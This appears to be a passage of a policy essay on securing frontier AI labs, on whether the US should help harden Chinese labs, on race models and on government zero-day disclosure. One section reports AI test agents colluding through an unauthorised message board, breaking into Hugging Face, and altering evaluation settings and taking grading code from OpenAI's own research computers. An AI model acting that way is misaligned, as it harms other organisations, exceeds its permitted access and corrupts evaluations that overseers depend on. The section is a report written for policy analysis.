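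A lab could also apply SL5 narrowly. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and how many of those rules a lab needs depends on what it is trying to prevent. A lab that only wants to stop the theft of weights may need fewer rules than one that also wants to stop sabotage or the theft of training methods.

### Whether the gap will last

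Criminals are gaining on states in at least one respect, access to zero-days. In 2024 RAND thought that a crime syndicate was fairly likely to find and use an individual zero-day but unlikely to have a large supply. AI systems that find flaws by the thousand, like those Lohn described, could quickly give syndicates that supply. AI also helps companies fix their software, so the advantage may not last, but a gang needs to find only one lab that has been slow to update.

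States are also good at attacks that depend on people or physical access, and AI probably helps criminals less with these than with hacking. Software cannot plant a bug in a meeting room, for example, and a gang has no government to protect it if police catch its agent. The gap between criminals and states should therefore shrink fastest in hacking.

Gangs can also acquire a state's tools without developing their own. The makers of WannaCry, a ransomware attack in 2017, used EternalBlue, an American hacking tool that had leaked. The attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. A weakness that only one intelligence service can use today may be available to every gang after one leak. Anthropic's exclusion of about ten non-state groups suggests that its security staff already place some attackers between gangs and states.

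A state that steals a model can lose it to someone else. Suppose a lab at SL3 has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its weights directly to terrorists and a 30 percent chance of losing them to a foreign intelligence service. If terrorists have a 5 percent chance of stealing the service's copy, their total chance of getting the model rises from 1 percent to about 2.5 percent. Most of the risk would come through the foreign service, whose security the lab can't improve.

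An intelligence service would probably guard a stolen model better than most companies could. But RAND points out that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and a model spreads to more machines once an army or a state-owned company starts using it. A government that keeps a way into its rival's labs should therefore consider the risk that its own stolen copy will leak. A government worried about terrorists also has reason to care how well its rival would guard any model the rival stole.

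### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a major AI company, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. These agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were a different kind of attacker from states or ordinary criminals. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

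According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five of the agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

RAND's classes are based on the assumption that a large attack needs a large organisation. An OC3 group has about ten skilled people, whereas 700 agents is closer to the headcount of an OC5 operation. A gang that could run hundreds of capable agents might do in weeks what once took a state's workforce, at least for the parts of an attack done on computers.

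The incident is weaker evidence about whether criminals can do this now. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and computers, and a gang would need its own supply of both. They started inside OpenAI's test environment, so they resembled disloyal employees more than outsiders when they reached its research computers. The grading code they took from OpenAI is far less valuable than model weights, and Hugging Face's business is sharing models rather than keeping them secret. The agents also didn't have to bribe anyone, get a job or plant a microphone, all methods in which states have a clear advantage.

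The break-in is stronger evidence that labs should count their own AI systems as insiders. Thiergart and colleagues had already included AI models that might steal themselves or sabotage research, and they say that defences against such models overlap substantially with defences against states. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A lab that strengthens its defences against its own agents will also hinder foreign spies, even if no government asked it to.

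### How much spying survives at each level

Most spying would probably continue at SL3. A top-tier state would find the weights harder to steal but could still use its zero-days, planted employees and other specialised methods. It would also keep most of its access to everything other than the weights, because RAND's levels mainly cover the weights. In a later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts rated human sources and careless procedures as highly feasible ways for all five classes of attacker to get training secrets.

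SL4 should stop most routine operations by intelligence services. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 of those a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. To steal the weights from a lab at SL4, a state would probably have to use one of its OC5 operations. It might well do that for the best model in the world, but not for the fifth-best. States outside the top tier would mostly have to give up. If a lab protected its research plans and training methods less strictly than its weights, states could continue to spy on those much as before.

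If SL5 works as intended, it would end nearly all theft of weights. It would also end much other computer spying, because the draft standard moves model development onto the isolated network along with the weights. Staff would still know the lab's plans and ideas. To stop those from leaking, a lab would need stronger measures, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say could include restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Many researchers would hate such rules, so some human spying would probably continue even under SL5.

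A government that wants to stop terrorists but keep spying on a rival's labs should therefore be most willing to help that rival reach SL3, and much less willing to help it go further. Going from SL4 to SL5 would add little protection against today's terrorists and gangs, and the helper would lose its best remaining chance of getting the weights. But if AI lets ordinary gangs defeat SL3, the government will have to choose again, and keeping those gangs out will then require giving up far more of its spying.

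## Whether the leader or the laggard gains from mutual hardening

The United States currently has the more capable models, and China is some months behind. The leader probably gains more from hardening its own labs than the laggard does, since it has more for spies to steal, but it can harden them by itself. Whether it should also help secure its rival's labs is a separate decision, and the leader's advantage there is much less clear.

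### Adding up the gains and losses

A government gains from helping a rival harden its labs if

Δ*p* × *H* > *s* × *W* + *R*

As before, Δ*p* is how much the help itself lowers the yearly chance of a theft by terrorists, *H* is the harm to the helper's own country, *W* is the value of a year's spying on the rival's labs, and *s* is the share of that value the help cuts off. The new term, *R*, is the loss to the helper from whatever the help reveals about it. *R* would be high for a list of software flaws and close to zero for general advice about login keys.

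The overlap between stopping terrorists and stopping spies is *s* / Δ*p*, where *s* is the share of its own spying that the helper loses and Δ*p* is the drop in the terrorists' chance of theft. If help ended half the helper's spying and lowered the terrorists' chance by 4 percentage points, the overlap would be 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5.

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units of value are arbitrary.

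| | Leader helps laggard | Laggard helps leader |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of theft (Δ*p*) | 4 points | 4 points |
| Harm from a theft (*H*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Terrorist harm prevented** | **40** | **40** |
| Share of spying cut off (*s*) | 50% | 50% |
| Value of a year's spying (*W*) | 30 | 200 |
| Intelligence lost | 15 | 100 |
| Cost of what the help reveals (*R*) | 5 | 5 |
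| **Net result** | **+20** | **−65** |

The leader would help with mutual hardening and the laggard would refuse, only because the laggard gets more from spying. The laggard's spies can bring home better models and methods than their country has, while the leader's spies mostly find things their own labs can already do. Either government would change its decision at the point where a year's spying is worth 70 to it.

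The laggard would also agree if it lost less intelligence by helping. For the same 4-point fall in risk, the loss would have to be less than 17.5 percent of its spying, an overlap of about 4.4. The general advice in the earlier example lowered the risk by 1 point and ended 1 percent of the spying, so its overlap was 1. The laggard would gain 10 units from giving that advice and lose 2, so it would agree as long as the advice revealed less than 8 units' worth.

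The table uses the same harm figure for a theft from either country. A model stolen from the leader would probably be more dangerous, which would give the laggard a stronger reason to help than the table shows. If the harm were above 2,625 instead of 1,000, the laggard would help even if it lost half its spying by doing so.

### What each side can do alone

A deal that covered both countries' labs would look better to both governments. The laggard would lose 65 by helping the leader, but if the leader's help made the laggard's labs safer by the same 4 points, it would get 40 back. It would then accept the deal if keeping the leader's spies out were worth more than the remaining 25. The leader would do better still, because it would benefit from better protection against terrorists at both countries' labs and would also keep the laggard's spies away from the world's best models. This is the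 standard argument that the leader gains.

Most of that last benefit doesn't require a deal. American labs can harden themselves without Beijing's agreement, and they would be unlikely to let Chinese engineers advise on their security. So the −65 matters less than it seems to, because the leader needs little help from the laggard.

Most of the useful help would probably go from the leader to the laggard. Whether the leader offers it depends heavily on *W*, the value of watching the laggard. Setting *W* at 30 may be too low.

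### How much a leader needs to know

The leader has little use for the laggard's weights, but it badly wants to know how close the laggard is. During the Second World War, the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

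In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to conclude that such knowledge usually makes a race less safe. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, which it subtracts from its capability, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is its chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

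Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, meaning that skill can matter twice as much as dropping all precautions. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if each knows both. With full information, the better team takes just enough risk to be sure of winning, so it takes more risk the closer its rival is.

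Knowing a rival's capability can also lower the risk in this model. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when the teams know each other's.

A state that spies successfully knows its rival's capability as well as its own. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore suggests that hardening between bitter rivals has a benefit missing from the comparison above, because it keeps them from knowing how close the race is.

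But the result depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a race between two states. The probability that state *i* beats state *j* is *e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ)), where *k* is capability minus precautions, *m* measures how decisive a small lead is, and *e* here is the mathematical constant. When *m* is low, the weaker state often wins by luck. As *m* grows, the race approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

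When the model includes luck, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer on average, except when *m* is high. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Much AI progress is iterative, so it isn't clear which result applies to the United States and China.

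In both models, the competitors choose their precautions once, whereas real states can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Both race forever if that risk is low enough, but if it is high enough, the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up, and the two firms then develop no faster than safety research advances.

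This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. If each firm sees the other's progress after a delay *L*, one that secretly goes to full speed gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can react. With a six-month delay and a safe pace of 60 percent of full speed (*g* = 0.6), the lead equals 2.4 months of full-speed work. A shorter delay makes cheating less attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more mixed result for firms that can't restart once they stop. Very slow detection can make endless racing self-enforcing. But when the firms only half trust each other, somewhat faster detection can also do harm, because each waits to see the other stop first.

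Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think both their models may apply to the United States and China. The model in which rivals can respond to each other seems closer to the real contest than the one in which they choose precautions once, since labs on both sides release several models a year. If so, intelligence about a rival may help to keep both sides cautious, and a leader that helps to harden the laggard's labs loses some of that intelligence. But the leader doesn't have to get this information by spying. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working in the labs could report on unreleased models. The more a government can learn from these reports, the less it loses when its rival's labs improve their security.

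These models suggest one more reason for rivals to cooperate, though none of them includes terrorists or spies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk rises from 42 to 53 percent when a third team joins, given an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and full information. A third country might join the real race by stealing a model, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want that. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms makes development faster and more dangerous.

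### When the laggard is shut out

A laggard that can no longer steal from the leader may compensate by taking more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move safely by 1 step or unsafely by 1.5. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

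Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis, players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often, and those who were ahead less often. The best predictor of a player's choice was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe move. This is weak evidence about governments, because the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the players risked a small payment, whereas a state would risk its security.

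*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a formal analysis, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stolen weights are one way to catch up, so preventing such a laggard from stealing them would make both countries safer. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap between two states raises the risk when they are bitter rivals.

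A laggard could also attack the leader. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that a country falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to strike before the leader wins. They propose a shared lab that would give both countries the best models at the same time. Espionage unintentionally has a little of the same effect, because a laggard that can steal the leader's models never falls very far behind. A leader that stopped the theft would keep its lead but might make its rival more desperate, and the rival's obvious response would be sabotage.

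In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how serious the danger is. Kreps thinks the main risk is a long period in which states can't tell how advanced their rivals are, while Brundage worries more about the speed of the race. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let a country escape nuclear retaliation, so a nuclear-armed laggard should have less to fear than Goldstein and Salib suppose. But Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a frightened government might attack over a threat that doesn't exist.

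Mueller also lists ways to prevent an attack on AI projects. Hardening and hiding the projects makes an attack less likely to succeed, and openness about them may give the rival less reason to attack. A leader that hides everything loses any benefit of openness. It could keep some of that benefit by securing its weights while telling its rival roughly what it is building.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that shares some discoveries if the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind can't credibly threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep sharing. Hardening that greatly widened the gap could therefore prevent such a bargain.

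### If the lead changes hands

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It was the first open model to beat closed rivals on a major coding benchmark, according to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank. Winning on one benchmark doesn't establish a general lead, and Rostoum expects computing power to decide the race. Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American firms get. Still, a leader should allow for the chance that it will be behind in a few years.

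Suppose a government's spying would be worth 30 a year while it leads and 200 a year if it falls behind. With the other numbers from the table, it should refuse to help if it puts its chance of falling behind above about 24 percent, because its expected value of *W* then exceeds 70. This assumes the help lasts, as a secure building or a well-trained security team would.

But if each government thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind, their interests become more alike. By helping the other, each would expect to lose 62.5 and gain 40, so neither would do it without getting help in return. If each made the other's labs safer by 4 points, both would gain another 40 and come out ahead, even before counting the benefit of keeping out spies. A close race could therefore rule out one-sided help but make a mutual deal easier.

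### Published models leave less to protect

The comparison so far assumes that both countries keep their best models secret. But Chinese companies have published many of theirs, so neither an American spy nor a terrorist has to steal those. Loke and Casper write in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model and check whether it meets a safety standard. They think this makes open models a good place for the two countries to start cooperating, since neither has to trust the other's claims.

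Publication reduces what the United States would lose by helping to harden Chinese labs, but it reduces the gain even more. If terrorists can download something nearly as good as the model inside the lab, a theft might add only a tenth of the harm in the example. The leader's gain then falls from 40 to 4. With so much public, its spying might be worth only 10 a year, but it would still lose 5 in intelligence and 5 in what the help reveals. That total of 10 exceeds the gain of 4, so the leader would now refuse.

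Hardening labs in both countries would protect much more in the United States than in China, because the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. A Chinese official could reasonably see a proposal for equal security as a proposal to protect American secrets. Chinese labs would still have unreleased models, training methods and plans to protect, though.

### Signs that China may close its best models

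In July 2026 Chinese officials spoke with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). A week later, MacCarthy wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. He thought Chinese leaders feared that the United States could use those models to attack Chinese networks, much as American officials feared the reverse.

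Yet companies kept publishing, and Kimi K3 came out that same month. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi called for openness as well as security and control in his July speech in Shanghai. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance them.

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that finds software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

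The draft falls far short of banning open models. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download within a week of the announcement. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply without doing so now, which seems about right.

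If China does close its best models, terrorists will have to steal them instead of downloading them. Better security at Chinese labs could then prevent more harm, but spying on those labs would also become more valuable. In the example, the leader's gain from helping would return to 40. The leader would help if the closed models raised the value of its spying from 10 to 60, and refuse if they raised it to 80.

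A company can also stop publishing a model's weights but guard them poorly. Labs that have been giving their weights away may have had little reason to protect them, but a closed model's weights would be worth stealing. Beijing would then have more reason to want Chinese labs to have good security, and Washington would have more reason to care whether they did.

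## How governments choose between fixing flaws and keeping them for spying

An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day can tell the software's maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. Pessimists about cooperation expect governments to put spying first. These decisions are a good test of that prediction, because a fix protects a rival's computers as well as the government's own.

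### The American process

In the United States, agencies are supposed to submit such flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that different parts of the government have in a flaw. The government created the process in 2010 and revealed it in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library. The intelligence director's office denied the story and said the process favoured disclosure. But agencies had not followed the process between 2010 and 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said only the NSA was reviewing its flaws at the time, and only internally.

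The first Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) described it as a response to calls for openness, which had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA hacking tools. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. Some, such as the CIA and the Defense Department (which includes the NSA), use flaws to spy, while others, such as Commerce and the Treasury, have more interest in getting them fixed. The NSA also runs the secretariat.

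Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it and whether a fix would reach most users. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and asks whether agencies could get the same results another way. It also considers how companies and other countries would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Its criteria don't directly include whether criminals could use the flaw to steal from a rival's AI lab.

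An agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day, and they have five days to say how each choice would affect them. If they can't agree, the board votes. After a vote to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the product's maker. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year, and within a day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting it. The board can also choose to tell only selected organisations, so it could warn American AI labs and leave Chinese ones exposed.

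Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, though they must report it to the board's chair. Because the first exemption covers purchases, an agency that wants a flaw it can keep has a reason to buy one instead of looking for its own.

Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were new, and the board had previously decided to keep the other ten secret. The one-page document omits how many flaws the board reviewed and how many it kept secret. Intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 the makers later fixed. A law requires public figures back to 2018, but when Zero Day wrote about the document, the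 government had released only the 2023 figures.

Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true of the new flaws in 2023, the board kept only about three. It also disclosed ten older flaws that year, so it had either built up a stock over several years or once kept a larger share.

The 39 disclosures are evidence that agencies don't always put spying first, since the fixes also protected any Chinese computers that ran the same software. A pessimist can reply that the agencies probably kept the best flaws, and that a few of those may be more useful to spies than hundreds of minor ones. The charter is also a policy that any president can change. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zero Day that the second Trump administration might reverse the default and keep flaws unless there was a reason to disclose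 them.

### How long a kept flaw stays secret

Keeping a flaw is much safer if nobody else is likely to find it. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, or pieces of code that make use of a flaw, that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the collection.

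Even at that rate, an agency that keeps 50 flaws should expect others to find about three of them each year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that others find at least one that year is about 95 percent.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher figure, with two or more unconnected parties reporting the same flaw in 12.7 percent of cases. It covered more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. The paper's first version gave higher rates for the browsers, partly because it counted duplicate reports generated by Google's automatic testing system. The researchers then checked the browser data by hand and corrected it.

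The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Ablon and Bogart studied the collection of a private group that wanted flaws it could turn into working exploits and may have searched where few others looked. Herr and colleagues' data included flaws in Chrome and Android, which many people hunt for, often with the same tools and for the same cash rewards. The studies also defined rediscovery differently. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw in the private collection as rediscovered when someone else made it public, while Herr and colleagues counted any two independent finders, whatever their skill.

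Herr and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the maker has released a fix, and the count effectively stops there. More than 60 percent of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that neither study measured how often a foreign intelligence service secretly finds the same flaw, which is what critics of keeping flaws most want to know. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the head of a company that sells zero-days thought 6.9 years was too long and put the average nearer one year. Ablon and Bogart's data partly support him, since the exploits that the private group had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average. The safest conclusion is that an agency can't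 assume the flaws it keeps will stay secret for years, especially those it bought.

### EternalBlue

Thieves can also steal an agency's tool for exploiting a flaw. EternalBlue, the NSA tool behind the WannaCry ransomware attack, exploited a flaw in the Windows file-sharing system. According to a 2017 Washington Post report, the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and a former employee compared the intelligence it produced to "fishing with dynamite".

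The agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, WannaCry used it to spread around the world and disrupted many British hospitals. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

The NSA's defenders can reasonably blame slow updating for much of the damage, because a fix was available two months before the attack. But far more computers would have had the fix by 2017 if the NSA had warned Microsoft when it first found the flaw. Outsiders can't weigh the damage against five years of intelligence, because the NSA hasn't said what it learned.

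Thieves may not need to break into the agency to get its tools. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Symantec suggested that the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If American spies use a flaw to break into a Chinese AI lab, Chinese spies may therefore learn how to use the same flaw against American labs.

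### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not tell foreigners other than the product's maker about an unpublished flaw. These rules can help get flaws fixed quickly, but they also mean officials may learn of a flaw before anyone has a defence against it.

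In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the flaw reports with other bodies, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence that Chinese spies can see the flaw reports, but it doesn't show which flaws they have used. In 2022 Microsoft said Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and suggested that the rule had contributed. The timing fits, but the increase could have other causes.

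Older evidence suggests that China makes choices similar to the American board's. The Ministry of State Security also runs a public database of flaws. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that this database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, but was much slower to publish some that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The operators later changed the publication dates.

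Officials have also punished a company that didn't tell them early enough. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because it had not informed the ministry promptly. Alibaba also develops frontier AI models, so its engineers now have good reason to tell the government about any flaw they find.

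The American process covers flaws that agencies find, buy or receive from partners. Under the Chinese rule, officials also learn of flaws that companies find themselves. Both governments have endorsed a UN norm on reporting flaws responsibly, but it allows each to keep some.

### One flaw in both countries' labs

Suppose an American agency finds a flaw in an open-source program that American and Chinese labs both use to run models across many chips. An intruder on a lab's network could use the flaw to reach a model's weights. The agency has three main choices.

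| | It tells the maker | It keeps the flaw | It warns only American labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American labs** | Safe from this flaw once they update | Exposed to anyone else who finds it | Safe from this flaw |
| **Chinese labs** | Safe from this flaw once they update | Exposed to American spies and anyone else who finds it | Exposed to American spies and anyone else who finds it |
| **American spies** | Lose a way into Chinese labs | Keep a way into Chinese labs | Keep a way into Chinese labs |
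| **Chinese spies** | Can't use it against American labs | Can use it against American labs if they find it | Can't use it against American labs |
| **Criminals** | Can use it only against labs that haven't updated | Can use it against both countries' labs if they find it | Can use it against Chinese labs if they find it |

If a Chinese agency found the flaw, it would have the same choices with the countries reversed.

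As an invented example of the first two choices, suppose a gang with this flaw has a 5 percent chance of stealing a dangerous model within a year, and a theft would do 1,000 units of harm. If the chance that a gang finds the flaw in a year is RAND's 5.76 percent, the expected harm from keeping it is 0.0576 × 0.05 × 1,000, or about 3 units a year. At the Android rate of 21.9 percent, it is about 11. An agency that expects 6 units' worth of intelligence from the flaw should keep it at the lower rate and disclose it at the higher one, so the disagreement between the two studies is large enough to change the decision.

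The agency also has to consider what Chinese spies could steal from American labs if they found the flaw. The country with the better models has more to lose from such theft, so it has more reason to get shared software fixed, even if its rival benefits too.

If the US government warned only American labs about a flaw so that it could keep using the flaw to spy on others, the secret would be hard to keep. Hundreds of engineers might learn of the fix, and one of them could mention it to a friend. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix, starting from only a rough idea of what the flaw involved. Chinese spies or a criminal gang could do the same with a leaked hint.

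### Project Glasswing and the flood of flaws

AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). In SecurityWeek's coverage of the analysis, Kovacs (2026) reported that flaws found by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code on a computer remotely. Spies and criminals prize such flaws because they often give an intruder control of the machine.

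Much of this work goes through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation among the partners, along with about 40 other organisations. When Anthropic announced the project, Mythos had already found thousands of zero-days, more than 99 percent of which were still unfixed. In June, *Policy Pulse* reported that Anthropic was extending access to the European Union's cybersecurity agency and about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

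None of Glasswing's named partners is Chinese, and Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control from using its models. Chinese labs can still install the fixes to software such as Linux, which runs in data centres in both the US and China. Glasswing has therefore made Chinese labs safer without any agreement between the two governments.

The exclusion matters most after a flaw is found but before it is fixed, when American companies may know about it and Chinese labs can't yet defend against it. N2K CyberWire reported that Anthropic was also helping the NSA deploy Mythos. In April, Uren (2026) had argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command needed models from every American AI company. The NSA could have a model without having Glasswing's list of unfixed flaws, but Chinese officials can't easily check that it doesn't have the list.

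A newer American scheme looks a little more like China's reporting rule. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding, checking and fixing flaws. The NSA's director has a part in setting it up, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Companies can choose whether to take part, unlike in China, but in both countries an intelligence agency may be able to see flaws before anyone has fixed them. The experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the clearinghouse might help organisations decide what to fix first.

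### Whether kept flaws are losing their value

Mass discovery makes a kept flaw less likely to stay secret. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models with comparable hacking skills or will have them in slightly less than a year. According to Aspen Digital, a researcher has already used the open Chinese model Kimi K3 to find new flaws. If AI raised the yearly chance that a gang finds the flaw in the example to 50 percent, the expected harm from keeping it would be 25 units, and the agency should disclose it unless it expected the intelligence to be worth more.

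Companies are also getting less time to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers a deadline before it publishes the details. That deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). A spy agency that has secretly found the same flaw will usually have less time to use it.

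Michael Daniel now argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the American process has to change because of the flood of flaws. Agencies get five days to comment on each one, so the process would struggle if they started finding thousands.

But AI also makes flaws easier to replace. An agency that expects each flaw to last only a few months can use it quickly and then look for another. If software contains many flaws, fixing one does little to protect a lab, because an intruder can use another. Ablon and Bogart made this point in 2017 as an argument for keeping flaws. That argument is weaker when defenders can find flaws in bulk, since they may eventually fix most of the ones an attacker's AI would find. Until they do, a well-equipped gang or spy agency will often be able to find a flaw that a lab hasn't fixed.

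For now, each flaw is worth less to spies, so a government gives up less by telling its rival about it. The United States and China could start with flaws in open-source software that labs in both countries use. A public fix would reach everyone, and neither side would have to let the other into its labs. The former American officials in Kimmel's poll were more hopeful about this topic than about most others.

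## When intelligence agencies weakened shared security standards

Intelligence agencies can also affect a rival's security by helping to write the standards that engineers follow. If American and Chinese officials wanted a common standard for protecting model weights, they would probably need advice from the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security. The NSA has advised on American encryption standards since the 1970s while also breaking foreign encryption. Its work on the Data Encryption Standard weakened that cipher in one way and strengthened it in another. It seems to have put a backdoor for its own use in a later standard, Dual_EC_DRBG.

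### How DES got a 56-bit key

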